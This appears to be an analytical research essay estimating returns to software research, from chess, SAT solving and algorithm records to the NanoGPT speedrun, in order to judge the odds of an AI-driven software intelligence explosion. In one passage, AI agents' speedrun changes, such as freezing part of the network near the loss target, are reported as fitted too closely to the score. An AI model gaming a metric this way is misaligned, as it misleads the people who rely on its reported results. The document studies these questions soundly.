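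Epoch AI argued in February that better data may account for most software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. At tenfold a year, six years of progress would be a millionfold gain, which seems far too much to attribute to the differences in design. Meanwhile, developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

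*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* reaches a similar conclusion from experience in the field. It lists very few algorithmic changes with a massive impact, and the main one, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, depends on having good problems. Patel and Han's experiments support this conclusion for small models. Patel and Han also found that the gains from data and from model design were mostly independent of each other. But they tested few of the methods that now attract the most money, such as synthetic data and material written by experts. Most of their datasets were different selections from the same collection of web pages, and selecting from a fixed collection can produce only limited gains.

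The argument from data isn't conclusive either. Some studies that try to exclude synthetic data and models trained on the outputs of larger ones still find very fast progress. Epoch AI considers better data and growing scale important but doubts that they fully explain the measured rates of progress.

If data matters this much, counts of papers or authors miss a large part of the research input. They leave out the contractors who write problems and grade answers, the companies that sell practice environments, and staff at AI companies who select data without publishing. Surge AI, one of the suppliers, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. Spending on this work has probably grown faster than the number of authors, so the true r would be lower than the published estimate.

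Suppose the number of authors grows by 0.6 a year on the natural-log scale, data work grows by 1.2, and the two matter equally. Total input then grows by 0.9, and r is a third lower than an estimate based on author count alone. If automation expands only the authors' half of the work, the r that matters for takeoff is half of this lower value, or a third of the original estimate.

Whether AI can take over the data work therefore matters at least as much as the count. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion could be less likely if data drives most progress, but they also list ways AI systems could improve data themselves, such as by checking and filtering it, inventing more varied problems and building practice environments. Epoch AI raises the possibility that better environments alone could drive an explosion. Checkable problems in mathematics and programming seem well suited to this kind of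 automation. It is harder to see how a company could automate the supply of data from expert judgment or physical experiments.

Training data can also improve efficiency without adding new abilities. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting treats this as a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation lets an automated company run more researchers of a quality it already has, but it doesn't by itself produce a better researcher than the one it copies.

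### The 2020 jump in chess

One change in chess resembles the arrival of a new kind of AI system. Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with rules that people had written and tuned. That year's jump in strength came from NNUE, a small neural network trained on examples to evaluate positions, so training data became a source of progress in chess too.

Stockfish's 2020 jump is only a partial counterexample to the contrast between narrow fields and language models. Stockfish gained a new method for the same task, and the jump appears in its record as a saving in computing power like any other. Even so, to fit the jump, Erdil and colleagues had to replace the usual bell-shaped randomness with a process that allows occasional large leaps upwards, and leaps like the one in 2020 are still rare in their simulations. They also deliberately included 2020 in the 80% of the data used to fit the model,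 keeping the rest for testing. Otherwise the fitted models would have given leaps almost no chance of happening, and the test would mainly have favoured whichever model happened to give them a slightly higher chance.

Language models may have had a similar leap more recently. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. The evidence for a sudden change is suggestive at best, because when Ho and colleagues tried a similar detection method on simulated data without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

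The chess fit assumes that such leaps happen by chance in the course of ordinary research. To forecast a takeoff, we would need to know whether ten times as much research produces them ten times as often, and Stockfish's eleven-year record contains only one, which is too few to tell.

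## How much room for improvement is left

Software can't keep improving forever, however often such leaps come. No algorithm will let a pocket calculator do the work of a top researcher. Once software uses as little computing as the task allows, doubling the total research effort can't make it more efficient, so r is zero. Eth and Davidson point out in their analysis for Forethought that r must therefore fall at some point, but it is unclear how fast.

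The Jones equation has no such ceiling, so with constant β and λ, efficiency can grow without limit. The values Erdil and colleagues fitted therefore describe each field over one period of its history and partly reflect how much room for improvement it had left at the time.

### Ceilings in narrow problems

For some problems, mathematicians can prove a limit on how much algorithms can improve. An algorithm that sorts n items by comparing pairs has to distinguish n! possible orders, and each comparison has only two outcomes. It therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a million items. Mergesort, a standard method that sorts small groups and then merges them, needs at most about 19 million. Further research can reduce that number by at most about 2.5%.

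Changing the problem can change how much improvement is possible. If the items are whole numbers from a limited range, a program can sort them by counting how often each value occurs, without comparing items. Sorting a million of them then takes only about four million steps.

In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) collected such proofs for 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the known methods for one problem. In 64% of the families, the best algorithm is already optimal, meaning its running time grows no faster with problem size than the proved minimum. Another 15% are close to optimal. These figures ignore constant factors, so an "optimal" algorithm could still become ten times faster. Liu also counts as optimal the NP-hard problems, for which nobody expects a fast general method. Among the 82 families whose running times grow more moderately, 50 are optimal.

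A field can run out of room for improvement long before anyone knows it. By 1968, researchers had a method for finding the smallest number of edits that turn one string of text into another. Two teams showed in 2015 that the method was essentially the best possible, assuming an unproved conjecture holds. For linear programming and matrix multiplication, Liu found only the trivial bound that an algorithm has to read its input. The usual way of multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while the input contains only two million numbers. Nobody can tell from that bound how much of the gap research could close.

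Most computer scientists believe that SAT solving has a worst-case limit, in that no algorithm can solve every SAT problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. But the problems people want to solve are often much easier than the worst case. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that when Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared solvers about 20 years apart, the new solvers on old machines solved about as many problems as the old solvers on new machines.

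Mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some quantities restricted to whole numbers, is also NP-hard. But *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that better software alone made its solvers 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that speed on a set of 1,892 such problems doubled every 13 months for 21 years, at a surprisingly steady rate. A worst-case limit is therefore a poor guide to how soon practical returns will fall.

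Chess is finite, so perfect play exists and no engine can surpass it. As engines approach it, more of their games end in draws and extra computing power adds fewer Elo points, as it did at high search speeds in hippke's tests.

But this is a ceiling on strength, and r measures how much computing a given strength requires. That amount could keep falling after ratings stop rising. The fixed conversion of 99 Elo points per doubling of computing doesn't account for this. If a doubling adds fewer points near perfect play, a ten-point gain there represents a larger improvement in efficiency than the same gain earlier, and the fitted r is too low.

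### The uneven progress of algorithms

Chess and SAT solving might be unusual, so it helps to look at many more problems. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the 113 algorithm families that Liu later studied through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They compared the worst-case number of steps for the first and latest algorithms in each family, then calculated the average yearly gain since the first one appeared.

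Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one that wasn't exponential. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the stalled families may have attracted little attention, already reached the optimum, or involved problems that remained too hard to solve at the sizes considered. Liu's results support the view that many of them had already reached the optimum.

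Progress in memory use is even rarer. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied a slightly larger set of families in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* and found that nearly 80% had shown no such progress since their first algorithm. Early algorithms may often have been close to optimal, since 84% of the problems now need working memory that grows no faster than the input.

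The average rate of improvement over an algorithm family's history can be very misleading. For example, one problem is to find the stretch of a list of n numbers that has the largest sum. In 1977 the obvious method took about n³ steps, and by 1982 Joseph Kadane had found one that takes about n. For a million numbers, that is a trillionfold gain in five years. No comparable gain has followed, because any method has to read the whole list. Averaged from 1977 to 2021, the gain is 87% a year, although r was zero for almost the whole period.

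Eth and Davidson nevertheless used the median family for a rough estimate of r. On problems with a billion data points, the median gain is 28% a year. They estimated the growth of research input from US programming jobs, which grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and from computer science degrees, which grew 20- to 25-fold. Those increases work out to roughly 7% a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4.

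This is weaker evidence than any of the five estimates from 2024. The result depends heavily on the choice of problem size:

| Data points | Median gain per year | Families improving faster than hardware | r, with input growing 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% | 0.9 |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% | 2.1 |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% | 4.0 |

Eth and Davidson chose the last row because AI uses large datasets. But a large dataset for training a model isn't the same as a large n in a sorting problem. Using the first row instead would put r below the threshold of 1.

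The input count is no more reliable, because most programmers never try to improve a textbook algorithm and nobody knows how many people worked on each family. The first algorithm in a family is also often a brute-force method that nobody would use on a large problem, so part of the measured gain comes from a very weak starting point. Other choices understate progress. Sherry and Thompson leave out approximate and parallel methods. They also count a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no gain, even if the new one is vastly faster, so SAT solving would show no progress under their measure.

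A more basic problem is that the median combines families at their ceiling with families far below it. With the same input growth, the stalled families have an r near zero and the fastest 14% have an r above 30, so the median of 4 describes neither group. Eth and Davidson advise treating that figure with particular caution.

### The distance left for language models

No one has proved a ceiling for a language model that does research, because no one can state the problem precisely enough. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses human learning as a reference point instead. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI can first replace every researcher at an AI company, its software will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below its ceiling.

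The first 2 to 6 orders of magnitude of improvement would bring AI up to the efficiency of human learning. By one estimate, a person's brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated researcher will take 10^28 operations to train and will then work about as efficiently as a human expert. On those figures, its training would be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's, and Davidson and Houlden add two orders of uncertainty either way.

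This part of the estimate is based on at least some numbers, but it depends on a guess about a future system. If the first automated researcher takes more computing to train, it counts as less efficient under this method, and the estimated room for improvement grows. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) started from a training run of 10^29 operations, the size they expected for GPT-6, and estimated 9 to 17 orders of magnitude of improvement, with a midpoint of 13. The later range has a midpoint of 11, so the central estimate fell by a factor of 100 within six months without any new measurement of the ceiling.

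The remaining 4 to 10 orders come from ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people. Davidson and Houlden guess a range for each:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| A larger share of learning time on relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
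| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3- to 10-fold |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
| Direct communication between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

Only the first row involves much calculation. Developers train language models efficiently by using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, but at one piece of data a second, it would take in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. If the same ratio held for brains, a smaller network trained on more data could perform as well with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. The brain may follow a very different rule, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, and one piece of data a second is an arbitrary way to count experience.

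The other rows are mostly guesswork. Multiplying all the low values gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10, a 10,000-fold reduction, because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

Even so, it would be a strange coincidence if the limit were just above the level of the first automated researchers. Eth and Davidson argue that humans are probably just the first species clever enough to do science, and that there is no reason to think they are near the limit of intelligence. This is a good argument for some room above human level, but it gives no way to choose between 3 orders of magnitude and 13.

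The estimate also measures something different from the chess and SAT records. Davidson and Houlden mean that software improvements could raise AI capabilities by the same amount as increasing training compute by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, not that a company could train the first automated researcher with a millionth or less of the original compute.

### How r might fall on the way

To use the ceiling in a forecast, a modeller needs a rule for how r approaches zero. Davidson and Houlden subtract the same amount from r each time software doubles, which is also a constant amount for each order of magnitude. If r starts at r₀ and the ceiling is D orders away, then after x orders

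r = r₀(1 − x/D)

Suppose r₀ is 1.7 and D is 10. Each order of magnitude of software improvement then lowers r by 0.17, so r reaches 1 after about 4.1 orders of magnitude, when software is roughly 13,000 times better than at the start. Software can still improve by almost six more orders of magnitude, but from then on each doubling takes longer than the last.

In general, r falls to 1 after D(1 − 1/r₀) orders. The table gives this point for several starting values, including three of the narrow-domain estimates:

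| Starting r | Ceiling 6 orders away | 10 orders away | 16 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 (linear programming) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 1.44 (computer vision) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 3.54 (SAT solving) | 4.3 | 7.2 | 11.5 |

If r starts only slightly above 1, acceleration ends early even with a very distant ceiling.

The rule also makes the acceleration much gentler. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the number of automated researchers makes progress about 23% faster, after allowing for fixed computing power and duplicated work. On that assumption, the pace of progress in the example with an r₀ of 1.7 peaks at about twice its level just after automation, then falls back to its starting level after about seven orders of magnitude. If r stayed at 1.7 for the first nine orders of magnitude, the pace would rise about 13-fold.

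Davidson and Houlden warn that their rule could be very wrong in either direction. Returns might fall early if many of the remaining improvements require huge experiments that a company with a fixed stock of chips can't run. If r fell with the square of the remaining distance, it would reach 1 after only 2.3 orders of magnitude in the example. Returns might instead stay high until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling.

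Past progress doesn't support assuming that returns follow a straight line. In individual algorithm families, a few large gains come at irregular intervals, often with no further gains afterward. Hernandez and Brown note that progress in mixed-integer programming looks steady partly because it is averaged over many problems of different difficulty. Language models also combine many techniques, so their returns may fall smoothly too, though not necessarily linearly. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, provides more direct evidence, and gains there have been shrinking.

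Another objection is that gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude have no precedent. Davidson and Houlden raise it themselves, noting that the largest gain they could find in Epoch AI's work was two orders in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2. The objection is weaker over longer periods. The estimated 22,000-fold gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 is 4.3 orders, although much of it depended on growing scale. The 780,000-fold gain in mixed-integer programming is 5.9 orders, just below their range, and none of it came from faster hardware.

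But that gain took 24 years, and the new solvers did the same job faster. The trillionfold gain in Kadane's problem is 12 orders of magnitude, but only over a brute-force method. None of these records includes a gain of 11 orders of magnitude, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, over software that was already good. This lack of precedent is a reason to put more weight on the lower end of the range, but it can't rule out the rest, because no earlier field has had automated researchers.

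### Young and mature fields

Because r falls as a field approaches its ceiling, a value from a mature field will tend to understate r in a young one, and a value from a young field will overstate r in one that is maturing. Under the linear rule, the size of the error depends on how far each field has come. If two fields would have the same r at the start of their development, then

r in the new field = r in the measured field × (1 − v)/(1 − u)

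where u and v are the fractions of the possible progress, counted in orders of magnitude, that the measured field and the new field have already made.

If Stockfish was halfway to its ceiling when its r was 0.825, and language models are a fifth of the way to theirs when AI takes over the research, the corresponding r for language models is 1.32. If Stockfish was a fifth of the way and language models are halfway, it is 0.52. Both pairs of positions are guesses, and the resulting values of r fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

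A field's age is an unreliable guide to how much improvement is left. People have been writing chess programs since the 1950s, and Stockfish had been improving for years when a neural network produced its largest gain. Its developers had been much further from the limit than the slow progress of their older methods suggested. A particular method can also reach its limit while the field still has plenty of room to improve. In linear programming, *PDLP* (2025) describes a method that converges at a rate matching the worst-case lower bound, but Liu found no useful bound for the problem as a whole.

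Old ideas can also make a field seem to be at an earlier stage than it is. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), one version of a commercial mixed-integer solver was almost ten times faster than the previous one, largely because its developers used a backlog of existing theory. Counting only recent research would credit the speedup to the wrong people and overestimate r, and the next release couldn't use the same backlog again.

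For takeoff models, the state of language models when automation is complete matters more than their state today. By then, partly automated research will already have found many of the easier improvements, so even an accurate estimate of r from current language models would probably be too high. Davidson and Houlden also apply their linear rule to the period before full automation, which lowers their central estimate of r from 1.7 to 1.2.

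## The NanoGPT speedrun as a test between the two settings

Computer chess and frontier language-model research differ in many ways, so nobody can trace a gap between their values of r to any single difference. The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It has an exact score, like chess, but entrants do much the same work as researchers who pretrain large models. They redesign the network, try new optimisers (the rules that adjust its weights during training) and make better use of the chips.

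Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had reached that loss in 45 minutes with a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Entrants may change almost anything except the text the model learns from. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target (p < 0.01). Every record and its code are public.

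The contest therefore leaves out better training data and post-training, as well as gains that appear only at large scale.

### Where the speed-up came from

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR classified all the records in April 2026 with help from an AI model. Ideas that contributors imported directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they adapted from existing work sped it up by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented for the speedrun by a factor of 1.6.

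Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new idea, the Muon optimiser. A third of the later records relied on new ideas. Contributors spent the first eight months mostly catching up with published research, and then had to find more of the improvements themselves.

METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Shallow changes, such as upgrading a software library, and moderate ones, which take some expertise, together made training about 21 times faster. The deeper ideas, including Muon, contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. One contributor cut training time by 30%, mainly by switching to a newly released tool for computing attention.

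A training run can get faster because it needs fewer arithmetic operations or because the chips do them faster, for example by spending less time idle. The second kind of gain is limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI models to estimate the number of operations behind each record and found that nearly all of the speed-up came from needing fewer operations. Everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. One likely reason is that Karpathy's code already used the chips well when the contest began.

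So the record mostly measures software efficiency in the sense takeoff models use. It doesn't give a natural yearly rate, though, because contributors applied years of published improvements within a few months. Gundlach spreads the roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2 came out, which gives 1.6-fold a year. The ablation experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply almost the same yearly rate at this scale, 1.58-fold. The agreement is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both methods cover, the ablations imply a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun 6.8-fold.

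### What another 1% costs

To estimate r we also need the research effort, which nobody recorded at the time. METR tried to reconstruct it in July 2026, when the list had reached 82 records. Two prolific contributors estimated that they spent 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each percentage point. An AI model then estimated the hours behind every record from its code and the discussion around it. The model's total for those six records was 37% below the contributors' estimate, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58.

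The corrected figure is about 16 hours of labour for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. All the records together took about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

These numbers are very rough. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of reading and experiments, while the AI model's guess, based on the small change in the code, was about 7. The estimate also leaves out the research behind imported ideas, as well as general thinking and discussion, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year.

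The first 19 records were much cheaper, at around $200 for each 1%. After that the price rose to about $2,500 and stayed there while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR had expected the price to keep rising. The contributors said that ideas were getting scarcer but their tools and intuitions were getting better, and these two effects may have cancelled out.

### Turning the record into a value of r

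r is about 0.52 when human labour is the input. Between record 19, in January 2025, and record 82, in April 2026, cumulative labour rose from about $50,000 to $250,000, which is 2.3 doublings. Training time fell by 57%, so efficiency doubled 1.2 times. If the labour estimates are all wrong by the same factor, r doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio between them.

It does change if the estimates miss more labour in one period than in the other. The table keeps the efficiency gain fixed and varies how labour is counted.

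| Labour counted | Doublings of labour | r |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated hours | 2.3 | 0.52 |
| Every record counts the same | 2.1 | 0.58 |
| Estimated hours, plus 500 hours of background thinking after record 19 | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| Estimated hours, plus $500,000 of outside research before record 19 | 0.45 | 2.7 |

The first two rows are close because the AI model's estimates have almost no trend from early records to late ones, so the measured labour is little more than a count of records. The $500,000 in the last row is only an illustration, but some correction of this kind is necessary because most of the early gains came from research that other people had already paid for.

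Another problem with using 0.52 as a constant is that r depends on when we measure it if each 1% improvement costs $2,500, however many came before. Once contributors had put in $50,000 of labour, another 1% of labour cost $500 and bought a 0.2% gain, so r was 0.2. At $250,000, another 1% cost $2,500 and bought a 1% gain, so r was 1.

The Jones model's estimates conflict just as much. With λ = 1, fitting the model to the full history of records gives a β of about 1.9 and an r of 0.53. Fitting it only to the period after record 19 gives a β near zero, as METR notes, and therefore an almost infinite r. METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range.

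The speedrun depends little on experiment compute, which makes it more like chess than frontier research. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For the contributor with 18 records, compute was about 5% of the total cost if each record took the average of 20 hours. If compute's share were instead about two thirds, as estimated for OpenAI, a λ/β of 0.52 would give a labour-only r of 0.17.

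### Diminishing returns, and a record that broke the trend

The speedrun's history seems to be evidence against a software intelligence explosion. The first 19 records made training 14 times as fast, while the next 63 took four times as much labour and sped it up by a further factor of only 2.3. A frontier company can't expect gains like those from the first 19 records, because its code already includes most of the published improvements that speedrunners had to add. On this view, automated researchers would have to work far faster than people to repeat even the overall 31-fold gain.

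The cost of another 31-fold speed-up depends on which reading of the data is right. At a flat $2,500 for each 1%, it would cost about $860,000, or three years of one person's work. At a constant r of 0.52, it would cost around $185 million.

One reply is that improvements will run out sooner in any small part of frontier training than in the whole. When one kind becomes scarce, a company can move its researchers to another, while speedrunners have to keep working on the same small model and the same text. I think this reply is right about data and scale, but the speedrun is broader than it may sound.

 

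METR found records that changed the architecture, the attention mechanism, the optimiser, how chips share work and the low-level code. A slowdown across all of these is harder to dismiss than a slowdown in one.

However, a pause in the records can be misleading. The record time stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A much larger drop came in autumn 2026. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists a set of changes that cut the time from 67.6 seconds to 39.9, and then describes a single new method that cut it to 6.7. That method reduced the time by a larger proportion than all the other records since January 2025 combined.

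The method uses the CPUs beside the H100s, which were mostly idle before. The CPUs build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text, showing which token usually follows each short sequence. The language model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much to rely on them, so it has less to learn itself.

A constant r of 0.52 can't plausibly explain this, because cutting the time from about 82 seconds in April to 6.7 in October would have taken roughly 120 times as much cumulative labour, or $30 million. If cumulative labour instead doubled to $500,000 over those months, which is a guess, r since record 19 would be 1.45, and one idea would have moved the estimate from well below the threshold to well above it.

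But the new method may be less useful to an AI company than to a speedrunner. Some of the test text, including passages from *Moby-Dick*, also appears in the table. On those passages, the loss falls from between 3.4 and 4.6 to almost zero. Brunborg says most of the gain comes from common phrases and ordinary text, but even there, a model that predicts phrases better using a table isn't necessarily better at research. The contest also scores elapsed time, so work on otherwise idle processors doesn't count against the score. Counting all the computing would show a smaller saving. Grace's warning about easily measured scores applies here.

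### What AI agents have contributed

Four of the 77 records that METR classified credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four were shallow or moderate, but so were many human records from the same months. In one, an agent called Station noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts came before these successes, or how much guidance the agents had.

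To compare agents with people more fairly, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would make the same progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and started them from record 78.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedups that held up when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizon was zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, $3,300, and made training about 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a gain of about 1%. People would be expected to gain about 4% for $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60% of the gains from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, because some of their changes, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was almost low enough, were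 fitted too closely to the target.

The horizon depends heavily on the uncertain price of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400 if people need $10,000 for each 1%, and drops to $120 if they need only $1,000. The agents may also have wasted money on experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks cheaper experiments would have made little difference to how far the agents got.

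METR explains the early plateau by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches may pick those apples faster than a person, but a second agent of the same kind will find the branches bare. Spending ten times as much on such agents therefore doesn't produce ten times as much research. A value of r from human work is of little use for predicting their returns until they can find the full range of improvements that people find.

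Other groups have had more success. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that its automated system cut the training time by nearly 3% in June, from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, though Brunborg doesn't list that time among the records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two coding agents on a separate track of the contest. Entrants on that track may change only the optimiser and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

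The agents reached that result by tuning and combining methods that people had published, some of them during the experiment. When Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI models, required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

By August the best human result on that track was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models without internet access, starting from 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human result, while Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. So the horizons METR had published a month earlier for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were already out of date as a guide to the best agents.

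None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The better models mostly found the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them more carefully, and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the training recipe had changed. That skill could still be very valuable in a field with many untried combinations. In the speedrun, imported and adapted ideas account for about 20-fold of the 31-fold gain. At a frontier company that has already adopted most known methods, the same skill would probably bring a smaller gain.

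### From the speedrun to large models

Muon is the clearest case of a speedrun idea that spread to large models. An optimiser normally changes a weight matrix much more in some directions than in others. Muon makes the change about equally large in every direction, using a few matrix multiplications because an exact calculation would be too slow. It cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024. Jordan reports that Muon reaches the same result as the usual optimiser with about a third less training text and adds less than 2% to the running time.

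According to METR, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later trained those models with Muon. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, some 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. Its developers evidently thought Muon worth using at that size, but we can't infer from their choice how much compute it saved.

Jordan and other contributors had already worked out many of Muon's details in a narrow domain, during an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. So a technique can pass from image recognition to a small language model and then to a very large one. But r may still differ among the three, because it also depends on how much work goes into the ideas that fail.

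A test at intermediate scale suggests that much of the early speed-up carries over to a larger model. In October 2024, Jordan used the speedrun's methods at the time to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5, while the small model was by then training about 3.6 times as fast as at the start of the speedrun. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the gain carried over. If the same share of later gains carried over, r would fall from 0.52 to about 0.37. Gundlach also finds similar gains at the two sizes, with slightly larger ones in the small model.

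Documented failures are harder to find. Jordan thinks logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's raw scores for the next token can be, is unlikely to scale. Lowering the limit from 30 to 15 cut the record time by about 5% in January 2025. But Jordan's view is a prediction, and contributors had borrowed softcapping from Gemma 2, a family of Google models much larger than the speedrun's. A safer example is a 2026 record that cut the time by 0.6% by fitting a software limit to the documents in the contest's own dataset. A company training on different text would have no use for that setting, yet the gain counts towards the speedrun's r like any other.

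## How takeoff models use the narrow-domain values

Most takeoff models are older than the speedrun estimates, so modellers who wanted a measured value of r usually took it from the 2024 paper by Erdil and colleagues. They had to decide which of the paper's five fields to trust and how to correct for the differences between those fields and frontier research.

### Two uses in March 2025

In their analysis for Forethought, Eth and Davidson list all five values but treat the vision value, 1.4, as the most relevant to cutting-edge AI.

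They then make two upward corrections. Gains from post-training and from faster thinking multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities could plausibly add another factor of two. Applying both in full to the vision value of 1.4 would give 5.6, but their best guess is a range of about 1 to 4. That range starts below 1.4, so they evidently also allow for the vision value being too high. For fixed hardware they lower the range to 0.5 to 2. If λ = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as long as the last when r is 0.5, and 29% less time when r is 2.

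Using the chess value instead of the vision value would hardly change this result. With the same two factors, the chess value gives a range of 0.8 to 3.2 before the reduction for fixed hardware. The SAT value gives 3.5 to 14, which would make acceleration look almost certain. For comparison, Eth and Davidson mention Davidson's earlier estimates for computer hardware: about 7 historically, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Those estimates count research spending, and Eth and Davidson warn that both may be too high.

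Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole economy, in which investors pay for chips and research, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output funds further investment. It uses a single default return on software research, about 1.25, instead of a range. Epoch AI supports this value with returns in fields such as vision and chess. At that value, doubling cumulative research makes software about 2.4 times as efficient.

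A return of 1.25 means something different in *GATE* than in a software intelligence explosion, because computing power keeps growing in *GATE*. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model treats algorithmic progress as a single quantity and leaves out how gains vary with scale. The default therefore does not correct for the larger computers that vision researchers acquired over the years.

### The chain from 1.4 to 1.2

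Davidson and Houlden explain each of their corrections in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They start with 1.4, the value for vision alone, which they consider the best data available. They double it to 2.8 because a company can use cheaper training to get more capable models, and raise it to about 4 for post-training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute stops growing, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware stops growing, and to 1.2 because software will be closer to its limits when AI takes over the research.

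The last reduction takes 30% off the value left after the earlier ones. It comes from applying their linear rule to the three orders of magnitude of progress they allow for before about 2030. The table shows the chess and SAT values with the same factors applied.

| Step | Factor | Vision | Chess | SAT solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published value | | 1.4 | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| More capable models | 2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
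| Post-training | 1.45 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 10.3 |
| Fixed experiment compute | 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Fixed hardware scale | 9/16 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Approaching limits | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.71 | 3.0 |

The same factors give 0.92 for linear programming and 1.35 for reinforcement learning. The upward corrections multiply r by 2.9 and the downward ones by about 0.3. These large corrections happen to nearly cancel, so the result is only 14% below the starting value.

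Davidson and Houlden then set a range from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. This puts 58% of the probability above 1, hence their roughly 60% chance of accelerating progress. With a range of the same width, the chance would be 34% for chess and 100% for SAT solving.

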